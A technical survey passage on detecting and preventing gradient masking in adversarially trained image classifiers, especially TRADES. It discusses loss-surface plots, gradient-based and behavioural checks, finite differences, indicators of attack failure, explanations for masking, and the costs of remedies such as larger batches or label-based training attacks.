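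Parts of such a plot can lie outside the perturbation budget. A pixel value moves by $a+b$ where $r_1$ and $r_2$ have the same sign, and by $a-b$ where their signs differ. The perturbation therefore stays within the budget only if $|a|+|b|\le\varepsilon$. On a square plot that runs from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ along both axes, the region within the budget is a diamond covering half the area, so a peak in a corner is not an adversarial example within the budget.

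The random direction $r_2$ also tends to look flat whether or not a model is robust. If the loss is linear, with a slope of 0.01 in absolute value for each of 3,072 input coordinates, moving the full 8/255 along $r_1$ raises it by 0.96. Moving the same distance along $r_2$ typically changes it by only 0.017, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

More seriously, the plot covers only two of the input's 3,072 dimensions. A plane spanned by two random directions contains, on average, less than 0.1% of the squared length of any given perturbation. Using the gradient sign as one direction doesn't solve this on a masked model, because the gradient there leads away from the adversarial examples. A more informative second direction would point from the clean image to an adversarial example that Square Attack found. The plot would then show whether a dip in the loss separates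 the two. It would still describe only one image, so an evaluator would need plots for several images, including some that PGD breaks.

The scale of the plot matters too. Guesmi and Shafique (2025) use a smooth loss surface as evidence that their defence, DRIFT, does not mask gradients. DRIFT passes each image through a randomly chosen small filter before a fixed ImageNet classifier. They plot the loss, averaged over 128 random draws, along two random directions of length 1, from −3/255 to 3/255. The loss varies by only about 0.00005 across the plot.

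A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values. A move of total length 3/255 changes each of them by about 0.008 colour levels, whereas the same paper's attacks can change each by up to four levels. The plot therefore covers a tiny part of the attacker's range, and almost any differentiable network would look flat at that scale.

### Attack trajectories on Fashion-MNIST

Low gradient agreement proves masking only if it never occurs in models without masking. Durgule provides some evidence on this from three small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One network was trained only on clean images. The other two were trained on an equal mix of clean and PGD losses, with perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table shows their accuracies under 20-step PGD with three restarts.

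| Training | Clean images | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded one complete attack, without restarts, on each of 3,000 correctly classified test images per model. At every step he measured the loss and the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and checked whether the prediction was still correct. Unlike SGCS, his similarity measure uses the gradients themselves instead of their signs and compares only successive steps.

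The abstract describes gradient alignment as similar in the two adversarially trained models, but near the start of the attack, the average similarity was 0.758 for the model trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with 0.2. The model with the lower similarity is more robust. Similarity rose later in the attack, and Durgule suggests that the attack explored a flatter region before finding a dominant direction. Low similarity can therefore occur in a model that is hard to break with PGD for reasons other than gradient masking.

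The loss curves were more alike, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, although the two models' accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concludes that a smooth loss curve is a poor measure of robustness. But he recorded these curves at a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar losses are unsurprising.

Durgule found that the number of steps before the first wrong prediction separated the models most clearly. The clean-trained model usually failed at once, the model trained with 0.1 failed at scattered times, and the model trained with 0.2 classified many images correctly throughout the attack. This measure partly repeats accuracy, since the share of images a model never misclassifies during the attack is its accuracy under that attack.

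For the same reason, masking cannot be detected from the number of steps to failure. Durgule did not study models known to have masked gradients and did not run AutoAttack, so his experiment provides evidence about false alarms but not about detection.

### Behavioural checks

An evaluator can also look for results that should not occur if the attack works. Athalye and colleagues listed several such results in 2018, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes them in a broader checklist. The main checks need only accuracy figures.

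- **More steps.** Accuracy should fall as the attack gets more steps and then level off. A large drop between 10 and 100 steps means that ten were too few. Levelling off does not prove success, since the attack may be stuck, as in the one-dimensional example.
- **One step against many.** PGD should do at least as well as FGSM. If it does worse, the gradients along its path are probably misleading or its settings are wrong.
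- **Larger budgets.** Every perturbation allowed at a budget of 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Robust accuracy therefore cannot rise with the budget, and a rise in accuracy under attack means that the attack missed something.
- **No budget.** With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace an image with any other, including one that the model assigns to another class. Accuracy should therefore reach 0%.
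- **Black-box attacks.** An attack without gradients should not beat a well-tuned attack that has them.

The last of these is the most useful for TRADES, because Square lowered accuracy on the unstable run much further than PGD-10 did. The no-budget check is probably much less useful there, because the model's gradients still help PGD-10 on many images, and a much larger budget would make it easier to find adversarial examples for the rest.

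The step size also affects the no-budget check. In the one-dimensional example, PGD with steps of 2 would remain stuck at the crest even without a budget, so the check would expose the masking. If the evaluator increases the step size along with the budget, the attack jumps over the crest and the check misses the masking that is still present at the original budget. An evaluator should run the check once with the original step size and enough steps to cross the full pixel range, and once with larger steps.

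### Ballot classifiers that fail the checks

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) give an example of an attack that fails even when it may change every pixel to any value. They trained networks to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot, using greyscale images of 40 × 50 pixels and no defence against adversarial examples. One training set contained only clearly filled and empty bubbles. The other added 423,703 artificial marks close to the boundary between the two classes. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-20 at a budget of 255/255, with every attack maximising cross-entropy. MIM is PGD with momentum.

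| Attack | Trained on clear bubbles | Trained with borderline marks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| PGD | 100.0% | 16.6% |
| MIM | 100.0% | 16.6% |
| APGD | 100.0% | 64.4% |

All but one of these figures are nonzero when they should be zero. On the network trained on clear bubbles, a single-step attack succeeds on every image, while three iterative attacks fail on every image. The iterative attacks all follow the gradient of the same loss, so their shared failure is not evidence of robustness. Mahmood and colleagues likewise cite the 2019 checklist to argue that running several iterative white-box attacks is not a useful analysis.

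The network trained with borderline marks also fails the larger-budget check. Its accuracy under APGD rises from 16.8% at 4/255 to 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255.

Mahmood and colleagues attribute the failure to rounding. For one image, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about $3\times10^{-43}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounded this to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient was also zero. On the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of PGD for all 1,000 bubbles they tested. A zero gradient would make FOSC zero and SGCS undefined.

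They then ran APGD with the difference between the two logits as its loss. This is DLR without its denominator, which uses the third-largest logit and so can't be computed with two classes. Accuracy fell to 0% on both networks at a budget of 255/255. On the network trained with borderline marks, it was 0% even at 4/255.

On the network trained on clear bubbles, however, accuracy at 8/255 stayed at 100% with the new loss, as it had with cross-entropy. A failed check shows that the attack is unreliable, and a better attack is then needed to tell whether the reported accuracy is too high. The TRADES models in question are unlikely to have this rounding problem, because their predictions on CIFAR-100 are far less confident and PGD-10 succeeds on many of the images.

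### Finite differences

An evaluator can test for incorrect gradients by moving the image a short distance $\eta$ both ways along a direction $v$ of length 1 and comparing the change in the loss with the slope that the gradient predicts:

$$\frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}\approx\langle v,\nabla_xL(x)\rangle.$$

With a small $\eta$, the two sides should agree if the program computes the gradient correctly, but agreement is little evidence that the gradient is useful to an attack. In the one-dimensional example, the slope at $\delta=0$ is 0.02, and a finite difference with $\eta=0.5$ gives exactly 0.02, yet PGD follows this gradient to the wrong peak.

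A larger $\eta$ tests whether the gradient still predicts the loss farther from the input. With $\eta=4$ the losses are 0.80 on one side and 0.20 on the other, so the finite difference is 0.075, almost four times the local slope. This mismatch shows that the loss is far from linear at the scale of the perturbation budget, though it doesn't locate the adversarial example. Ordinary curvature also causes some mismatch, so the evaluator needs to compare these values with those from a model without gradient masking.

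Random directions make the check weak on large images. Guesmi and Shafique applied it to DRIFT with a vision transformer, using ten random directions per image and $\eta$ between 0.0001 and 0.01. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they take as evidence of informative gradients. The median gradient length was 1.67. In 150,528 dimensions, the slope along a random unit direction is then typically $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.004.

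The mismatch is at least as large as the predicted slope. A faulty program that returned zero for every gradient would have produced a mismatch of about the same size. Checking along the gradient direction would be much more sensitive, because the predicted slope would be 1.67 instead of 0.004. Dividing the mismatch by the predicted slope would also make the result easier to interpret.

Other results in the same paper confirm that passing these checks is not enough. The attack on DRIFT has to average gradients over random draws of the filter. At a budget of 4/255, the vision transformer kept 57.6% accuracy when the attack averaged five draws per step, 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty. The paper's main adaptive evaluation uses five draws, so it overestimates robustness by at least 19 points, and accuracy was still falling at twenty draws.

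### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turn several of these checks into automatic tests on individual attack runs. They propose six indicators, each linked to a remedy:

- the gradient is missing or zero;
- the model's output changes at random between evaluations;
- the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different point;
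- the loss is still improving when the attack stops;
- an attack succeeds on a substitute model but fails on the target;
- the attack fails even without a budget.

The third indicator, silent success, identifies a fault in the attack program that can go unnoticed in accuracy figures. Suppose PGD attacks the one-dimensional example from $\delta=0$ with steps of 5.5. The first step reaches 5.5 and the second reaches the edge at 8, and the model is wrong at both points. The slope at 8 moves the attack back to 2.5, and it then alternates between −3 and 2.5. After ten steps it is at −3, where the prediction is correct. A program that tests only the final point counts the input as robust, although the attack found a misclassified point on the first step. Testing the prediction after every step fixes this and requires one extra forward pass, for the final point.

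With steps of 2, the same example would probably pass most of these tests. Its gradients are available, its predictions are stable, the attack never passes through an adversarial example, and the loss stops improving after the first few steps. Only the attack without a budget would reveal the problem, and only with short steps. TRADES models therefore still need to be tested with Square and transfer attacks, even when the gradient attack appears to run correctly.

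### Which masking each check detects

The table assumes a PGD attack with cross-entropy loss. A result in the middle column is a reason to investigate further, because poor attack settings can also produce such a result in several of the checks.

| Check | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FOSC | An attack that stops while the loss could still rise, as in the unstable TRADES run | Vanishing gradients, and attacks that converge to a low maximum |
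| SGCS | Slopes that keep changing sign during the attack | A smooth path to the wrong edge of the budget |
| Loss-surface plot | Ruggedness near one image along the plotted directions | Peaks in any other direction |
| Finite differences, small $\eta$ | Missing or incorrect gradients | Correct gradients that lead to a low maximum |
| Finite differences, large $\eta$ | A loss that is far from linear within the budget | Irregularities away from the tested directions |
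| More steps | An attack that stops too early | An attack stuck at a crest |
| Larger budgets | Accuracy that rises with the budget, as in the ballot classifier | Masking that inflates accuracy at every budget by a similar amount |
| No budget | Gradients that vanish or give no usable direction | Masking at small budgets, if larger steps can jump over it |
| Square or transfer attack | Adversarial examples that gradients fail to reach, whatever the cause | Images on which the black-box attack fails too |

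## Why TRADES masks gradients, and what stops it

Li and colleagues attribute the masking to the network overfitting to TPGD, the attack used in TRADES training, until TPGD returns perturbations that do little harm. The KL penalty then no longer trains the network against harmful perturbations, although these still exist. This resembles catastrophic overfitting, except that the training attack takes ten steps instead of one. Their evidence is two observations made during training and one experiment in which they replaced the training attack, and only the experiment can show that TPGD causes the masking.

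### Accuracy on perturbed training images

In unstable runs, the model classifies TPGD-perturbed training images almost as accurately as clean ones, and sometimes more accurately. An effective attack should lower accuracy considerably, so TPGD is a weak attack in these runs.

If clean and adversarial accuracy are merely close, the cause could also be memorisation. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2022) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation such as data augmentation or weight decay. With both PGD-AT and TRADES, the network reached almost 100% training accuracy on clean images and under PGD-10. The two accuracies were close because the network had fitted almost every training image, not because the attack was failing.

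Memorisation cannot explain accuracy that is *higher* on perturbed images than on clean ones. Accuracy rises only if TPGD corrects more predictions than it makes wrong. For example, if a network classifies 60% of clean images correctly, and TPGD makes 5% of all predictions wrong and corrects 6%, accuracy rises to 61%. An attack that uses the true label would rarely correct a prediction, but TPGD only moves the prediction away from the clean one, so it can move a wrong prediction to the right class.

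The excess therefore shows that many of TPGD's perturbations are harmless, but not why. The gradients may point in poor directions for the attack, or the attack may achieve its objective by producing a large but harmless change in the prediction. The validation results for the unstable run examined earlier suggest that the choice of objective matters, because PGD-10, which uses the label, still caused the model to misclassify about half of the images it had classified correctly. Running both attacks on the same training images would test this more directly.

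### The spike in the KL gradient

Each weight update in TRADES combines two gradients with respect to the weights, one from the cross-entropy on clean images and one from the KL penalty. Li and colleagues recorded the norm of each during an unstable run. At epoch 102, when the first signs of instability appeared, the norm of the KL gradient spiked while that of the cross-entropy gradient stayed steady. The instability therefore comes from the KL penalty.

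A large KL gradient may seem to contradict the idea that TPGD has become harmless, but the two are compatible. With two classes, let $m$ and $m'$ be the true class's lead in logits on the clean and the perturbed image, and let $p$ and $q$ be the corresponding probabilities of the true class. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=(q-p)\,\nabla_\theta m'+p(1-p)(m-m')\,\nabla_\theta m.$$

Both terms vanish if the perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. Suppose $m=1$. If TPGD makes the prediction wrong, with $m'=-1$, the factors in front of the two gradients are −0.46 and 0.39. If it makes the prediction more confident, with $m'=3$, they are 0.22 and −0.39. A harmless perturbation can thus produce a KL gradient of about the same size as a harmful one.

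If TPGD could no longer change the predictions at all, the KL gradient should shrink. The spike therefore fits better with TPGD making large but harmless changes to the predictions, or finding harmful perturbations in some batches but not others. Recording how TPGD changes the probability of the true class would distinguish these cases.

The spike could cause the masking, result from it, or share a cause with it. Li and colleagues compare epochs, which are too far apart to show which came first. Each epoch has 195 updates, and the drift that preceded the collapse in Pan's study took 200 to 300 batches, so most of a similar process would fit between two measurements. Capping the norm of the KL gradient could test whether the spike causes the masking. If runs became masked just as often with the cap, the spike would only be a symptom.

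A gradual rise in the KL gradient is normal, and only a sudden jump is a warning sign. When Dong and colleagues measured the gradients in TRADES, the KL gradient was much smaller than the cross-entropy gradient at first but larger later in training.

### Replacing the training attack

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues kept the TRADES loss but replaced TPGD with a PGD attack that uses the true label. The PGD–AutoAttack gap was 4.2 points, compared with an average of 14.7 in unstable runs with TPGD and 4.3 in regular ones. Clean accuracy fell from 53.4% to 50.3%.

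The researchers changed the attack themselves, so this is causal evidence if there are enough runs to rule out luck. At the default settings, seven of ten runs with TPGD were unstable. If the true rate is 70%, all three runs would be stable by chance 2.7% of the time. If it is 35%, the lower end of the 95% interval, this would happen 27% of the time.

The experiment does not show that TPGD causes masking through overfitting. A label-based attack always pushes towards an error, so the same β gives the network more training against harmful perturbations. Raising β has a similar effect, and it also makes unstable runs rarer and lowers clean accuracy. The new attack may help because it makes the penalty more effective, whether or not the network had overfitted to TPGD. To separate these explanations, a trainer could keep TPGD, raise β until clean accuracy falls to 50.3%, and count the unstable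 runs. If instability disappeared there too, the strength of the penalty would be enough to explain the result.

Training attacks that use the label can also cause gradient masking. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared several losses for the training attack on CIFAR-10 and found that a margin loss, which uses the label, caused noticeable masking. Any training attack may have weaknesses that the network can learn to exploit, but label-based cross-entropy seems comparatively safe.

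In the same paper, TRADES had its best robust accuracy with a cross-entropy attack when trained without extra data, though the KL attack was better with additional unlabelled images. This suggests that someone training on CIFAR-100 without extra data has little reason to expect switching to cross-entropy to reduce robust accuracy, although the comparison used a different dataset.

### Stable gradients under random labels

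Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, so that a network could fit the data only by memorising it. PGD-AT failed to converge, while TRADES, with β = 6, reached nearly 100% training accuracy both on clean images and under PGD-10. They attribute the difference to gradients that are unstable in PGD-AT and relatively stable in TRADES. This seems to contradict the account of instability in TRADES.

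Stability here means that the gradient with respect to the weights changes little when the weights change little. To explain why PGD-AT lacks it, they assume that moving the image by a distance $r$ changes the weight gradient of the cross-entropy loss by at most $Kr$. For two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and with $J$ for the worst-case loss within the budget, they derive

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\|_2\;\le\;\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)\|_2+2\varepsilon K,$$

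where $L$ is the loss on the clean image. As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero, but $2\varepsilon K$ remains. A tiny update can make a different perturbation the worst one, and the gradient then jumps. The theorem allows such jumps without showing that they occur, so they also measured how much the gradient changed when they moved the initial weights of a network slightly. It changed abruptly for PGD-AT and much more smoothly for TRADES.

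The symmetry of the KL penalty helps explain this smoothness. For small perturbations, $\delta$ and $-\delta$ give nearly the same penalty and nearly the same weight gradient, so both barely change if an update makes TPGD switch from one perturbation to the other. In PGD-AT, the same switch changes the gradient noticeably. This argument no longer holds once perturbations change the predictions strongly, as they do later in training.

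The clean cross-entropy term also helps TRADES converge on random labels. TRADES memorised the clean images first, and for about 25 epochs clean accuracy rose while robust accuracy did not. When Dong and colleagues added a clean cross-entropy term to PGD-AT and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss, PGD-AT converged on random labels too. This doesn't answer Engstrom and colleagues' objection to using such a term in logit pairing, because a loss that is easy to minimise can still allow a solution with little robustness.

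These results therefore don't conflict with those of Li and colleagues, since a network can train smoothly for a hundred epochs and then become masked. Dong and colleagues measured the stability of weight gradients at the start of training on CIFAR-10, while the spike Li and colleagues found occurs at epoch 102 on CIFAR-100, with a lower β and correct labels. Gradient masking is also a property of the gradient with respect to the image, which Dong and colleagues did not study.

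### Conflict between the two parts of the loss

A rival explanation could start from the gradient conflict mentioned earlier, in which the KL penalty works against the cross-entropy term. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (ICLR 2025) finds that the gradients of these two terms conflict in many layers of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. It defines conflict as a negative inner product, which means that a small gradient step that lowers one loss raises the other.

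To find the source, Waseda, Chang and Echizen split the distance between a clean output $z$ and a perturbed output $z'$ into two terms. If $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a quantity that the weight update treats as fixed, the gradient of the distance is the same as the gradient of

$$D\big(z',\mathrm{sg}(z)\big)+D\big(\mathrm{sg}(z'),z\big).$$

In experiments with a simple penalty on internal features, minimising only the second term, which moves the clean output, caused strong conflict. Minimising only the first term caused little conflict, so the second term is the harmful one.

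The evidence suggests that gradient conflict alone is not enough to cause masking, though it could in principle encourage it. When lowering one loss raises the other, making the attack fail would be an easy way to lower the penalty without raising the clean loss. But the TRADES model that showed this conflict has an AutoAttack accuracy of 48.54% on CIFAR-10, which is ordinary for its size.

They then built a version of TRADES without the harmful term. It adds a cross-entropy loss on perturbed images and uses separate batch normalisation for clean and perturbed images, because the two have different statistics.

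| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| Modified TRADES | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| Modified, with the harmful term restored | 82.13% | 48.97% |
| Modified, with shared normalisation | 80.90% | 49.93% |

The full modification raises clean accuracy by more than four points and leaves AutoAttack accuracy unchanged. Gradient conflict therefore seems to affect mainly how much clean accuracy a network loses when it is trained for robustness. The paper and the overfitting explanation concern different problems, and a network can have both.

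The effect of batch size is another reason to doubt that conflict causes the masking. With the simple feature penalty, about half of the weights had conflicting gradients at every batch size tested. That share seemed to grow with larger batches, while unstable TRADES runs became rarer. The comparison is only approximate because the penalties differ. Two unrelated gradients would also have opposite signs on about half of the weights by chance.

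Removing the harmful term in a setting where most runs are unstable would directly test whether conflict causes the instability. If the share of unstable runs stayed the same, conflict would be an unlikely cause.

### A large gap on SVHN

A table in Dong and colleagues' study of robust overfitting contains what appears to be an independent case of masking in TRADES. They trained a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the test images. They ran the C&W attack for 1,000 steps.

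| Training | PGD-10 | PGD, 1,000 steps | C&W | AutoAttack | PGD-10–AutoAttack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 54.51% | 52.22% | 48.66% | 46.61% | 7.9 |
| TRADES | 59.50% | 52.78% | 52.76% | 40.36% | 19.1 |
| TRADES with temporal ensembling | 59.81% | 58.24% | 54.00% | 51.45% | 8.4 |

Running PGD for 1,000 steps closes less than seven points of the 19-point gap for TRADES. Switching to the C&W loss closes no more, so the remaining 12 points aren't due to too few steps or the cross-entropy loss. Masking probably explains them, although only measuring accuracy under Square separately could confirm this. TRADES is six points worse than PGD-AT under AutoAttack, but appears five points better under PGD-10.

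Judging by the sweeps of Li and colleagues, SVHN's ten classes and the learning rate, which started at 0.01 and decayed, should both make masking less likely. The batch size of 128 should make it more likely, but the ratio of learning rate to batch size is still only a fifth of their default. Those sweeps therefore cannot be used as a list of safe settings for other datasets.

Temporal ensembling adds a penalty that keeps the prediction for a perturbed image close to a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the clean image. Dong and colleagues designed it to stop networks from memorising labels with too much confidence. The average changes slowly, so it is a steadier target than the current clean prediction, which each update also moves. Temporal ensembling raised AutoAttack accuracy by 11 points and PGD-10 accuracy by only 0.3, which brought the gap between the two close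 to that of PGD-AT. These results come from one network per method, so a lucky seed could also explain the improvement. If the effect holds across seeds, temporal ensembling may prevent masking without a label-based attack.

In the same table, TRADES has an accuracy of 29.93% under PGD-10 and 24.61% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, an ordinary gap. Temporal ensembling raised the AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.7 points.

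### Runs that recover without help

In some unstable TRADES runs, gradient masking goes away without any change to the training, and the network's robustness is no longer overestimated. Li and colleagues call this self-healing.

Catastrophic overfitting seems harder to reverse than gradient masking in TRADES, since the training loss in Pan's study was barely lower for the robust weights. TRADES may differ because TPGD starts from fresh noise each time. If it sometimes finds a harmful perturbation in a masked network, the penalty and its gradient become large and can push the weights away from the masked state. The spike in the KL gradient is consistent with this explanation, but no experiment has tested it.

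A run that recovers from masking can still produce a masked model, because the usual rule of keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score favours masked epochs, even if later ones are healthy. The last checkpoint could then be much more robust than the selected one. Saving both and running Square on each would reveal the difference.

Spontaneous recovery also makes remedies harder to evaluate. If half of all masked runs recovered on their own within ten epochs, a useless treatment would appear to cure half of the runs it was applied to. Triggering the treatment on a high FOSC value adds to the problem, because an unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a lower one anyway. Measuring the treatment's effect therefore requires a comparison with untreated runs.

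### Adding noise when FOSC jumps

Li and colleagues modelled their remedy on these recoveries. When FOSC passes a threshold, the program adds Gaussian noise to the images in the next ten batches and does not save the current checkpoint. These batches contain 2,560 images, about 5% of an epoch, so most of the training is unchanged.

With this remedy, the gap was 4.5 points and the selected models were about as robust as those from regular runs. Their AutoAttack accuracy was 20.0%, compared with averages of about 20.1% in regular runs and 12.9% in unstable ones.

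TPGD starts very close to the image it receives, so a network can learn to mislead it there. The noise could help by moving the starting point, which may let the attack reach harmful perturbations it would otherwise miss. Very small noise would leave TPGD in the same misleading region. Random starts delay catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training, possibly for a similar reason.

But the checkpoint rule alone could produce the whole result. In the run with the spike at epoch 102, rejecting the masked checkpoints would still leave many earlier, unmasked ones to choose from. No test separates the effect of the rule from that of the noise.

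Such a test would need little additional training. Refusing to save a checkpoint doesn't affect the weights, so the rule can be applied afterwards to untreated runs that saved a checkpoint and a FOSC value for every epoch. The evaluator would compare the AutoAttack accuracy of the checkpoints chosen by the usual rule and by the FOSC rule. To measure the effect of the noise, treated and untreated runs should start from the same seeds and be compared on the share of *all* epochs that are masked, since this doesn't depend on which checkpoint the program keeps.

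*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) is a precedent for intervening during training. Its method, FastAdv+, trains with a fast single-step attack and uses PGD training to recover from catastrophic overfitting. Since the network might then have overfitted to PGD, the paper tests it immediately after the recovery with PGD-10, 50-step PGD with ten restarts, C&W and FAB, and finds it robust. All four attacks use gradients, so adding Square, which doesn't, would be useful. Testing the network right after the intervention is a good way to tell whether its weights were repaired, and the same test would work for the noise remedy.

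*Auto-ART* lists the Gaussian noise among ways to mitigate masking during training. The list comes from a review of earlier papers, so it is not an independent test of the remedy.

### Why flattening the loss in the weights failed

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, looked like a promising alternative. For each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the training loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss is flat, meaning that small changes to them raise it little.

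Two results gave good reason to expect weight perturbation to help. Dong and colleagues compared four measures of model complexity and found that flatness in the weights most reliably predicted how well robustness carries over to new images. On CIFAR-100, Waseda, Chang and Echizen list a large network's AutoAttack accuracy as 28.86% with weight perturbation and 26.88% with plain TRADES. The first figure comes from the original paper on weight perturbation and the second from their own reproduction, so the training setup may explain part of the difference.

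In Li and colleagues' tests at β = 3, however, all ten runs with weight perturbation were unstable, compared with seven of ten without it. The difference is too small to show that weight perturbation makes masking worse (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21), but it clearly does not prevent masking at this setting. They tried weight perturbation only at β = 1 and β = 3, so it could still work with a higher β.

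The failure makes sense because a loss can be flat in the weights without being smooth in the image. Weight perturbation makes the training loss less sensitive to changes in the weights. If TPGD misses the harmful image perturbations, a masked network has a low training loss, which can stay low when the weights shift slightly. Pan's results show that this can happen in FGSM training. The failure of weight perturbation also counts against the idea that noisy training simply drives TRADES into a sharper minimum of the loss, because penalising sharp minima should then have helped.

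### The cost of each remedy

Some remedies make masking less likely, and others only keep a masked model from being selected. The table compares them for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with Li and colleagues' default settings as the starting point.

| Remedy | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher β | Fewer unstable runs | Lower clean accuracy |
| Batch size of 512 instead of 256 | 0 of 10 runs unstable instead of 7 of 10 | More memory, half as many updates per epoch |
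| Lower learning rate | Fewer unstable runs | Slower training |
| Label-based training attack | Gap of 4.2 points | 3.1 points of clean accuracy |
| Noise and checkpoint rule | Gap of 4.5 points | Little compute, but a threshold to calibrate |
| Retraining with a new seed | 3 stable runs in 10 | A full training run per attempt |
| Square on ten saved checkpoints | Finds masked checkpoints but does not prevent masking | About ten epochs of compute, or 5% of a run |

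For a model that is already trained, checking the saved checkpoints with Square takes the least compute and may turn up a healthy one. Retraining with the same settings takes much more, and each new model also needs a check with Square. If 70% of runs are unstable, a researcher needs 3.3 runs on average to get a stable one, but that rate is uncertain, and the average could be anywhere from 1.5 to 14. At a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable, so changing only the seed is unlikely to help.

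For a new training run, a larger batch is the best-supported way to prevent gradient masking. Unlike a higher β or a label-based attack, it does not directly change the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. It may still affect accuracy, because the network gets fewer updates in the same number of epochs. Training for more epochs would make up for the lost updates, but no experiment has shown that a batch size of 512 still prevents masking in longer runs.

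If larger batches don't fit in memory, the choice between a higher β and a label-based attack depends on how much clean accuracy each loses for the same robustness. The 3.1-point loss applies to one value of β, and lowering β after switching to the label-based attack might recover some of it. The switch takes only a few lines of PyTorch code and uses the same number of attack steps, so a researcher can try both options on a few seeds and compare their clean, Square and AutoAttack accuracies.
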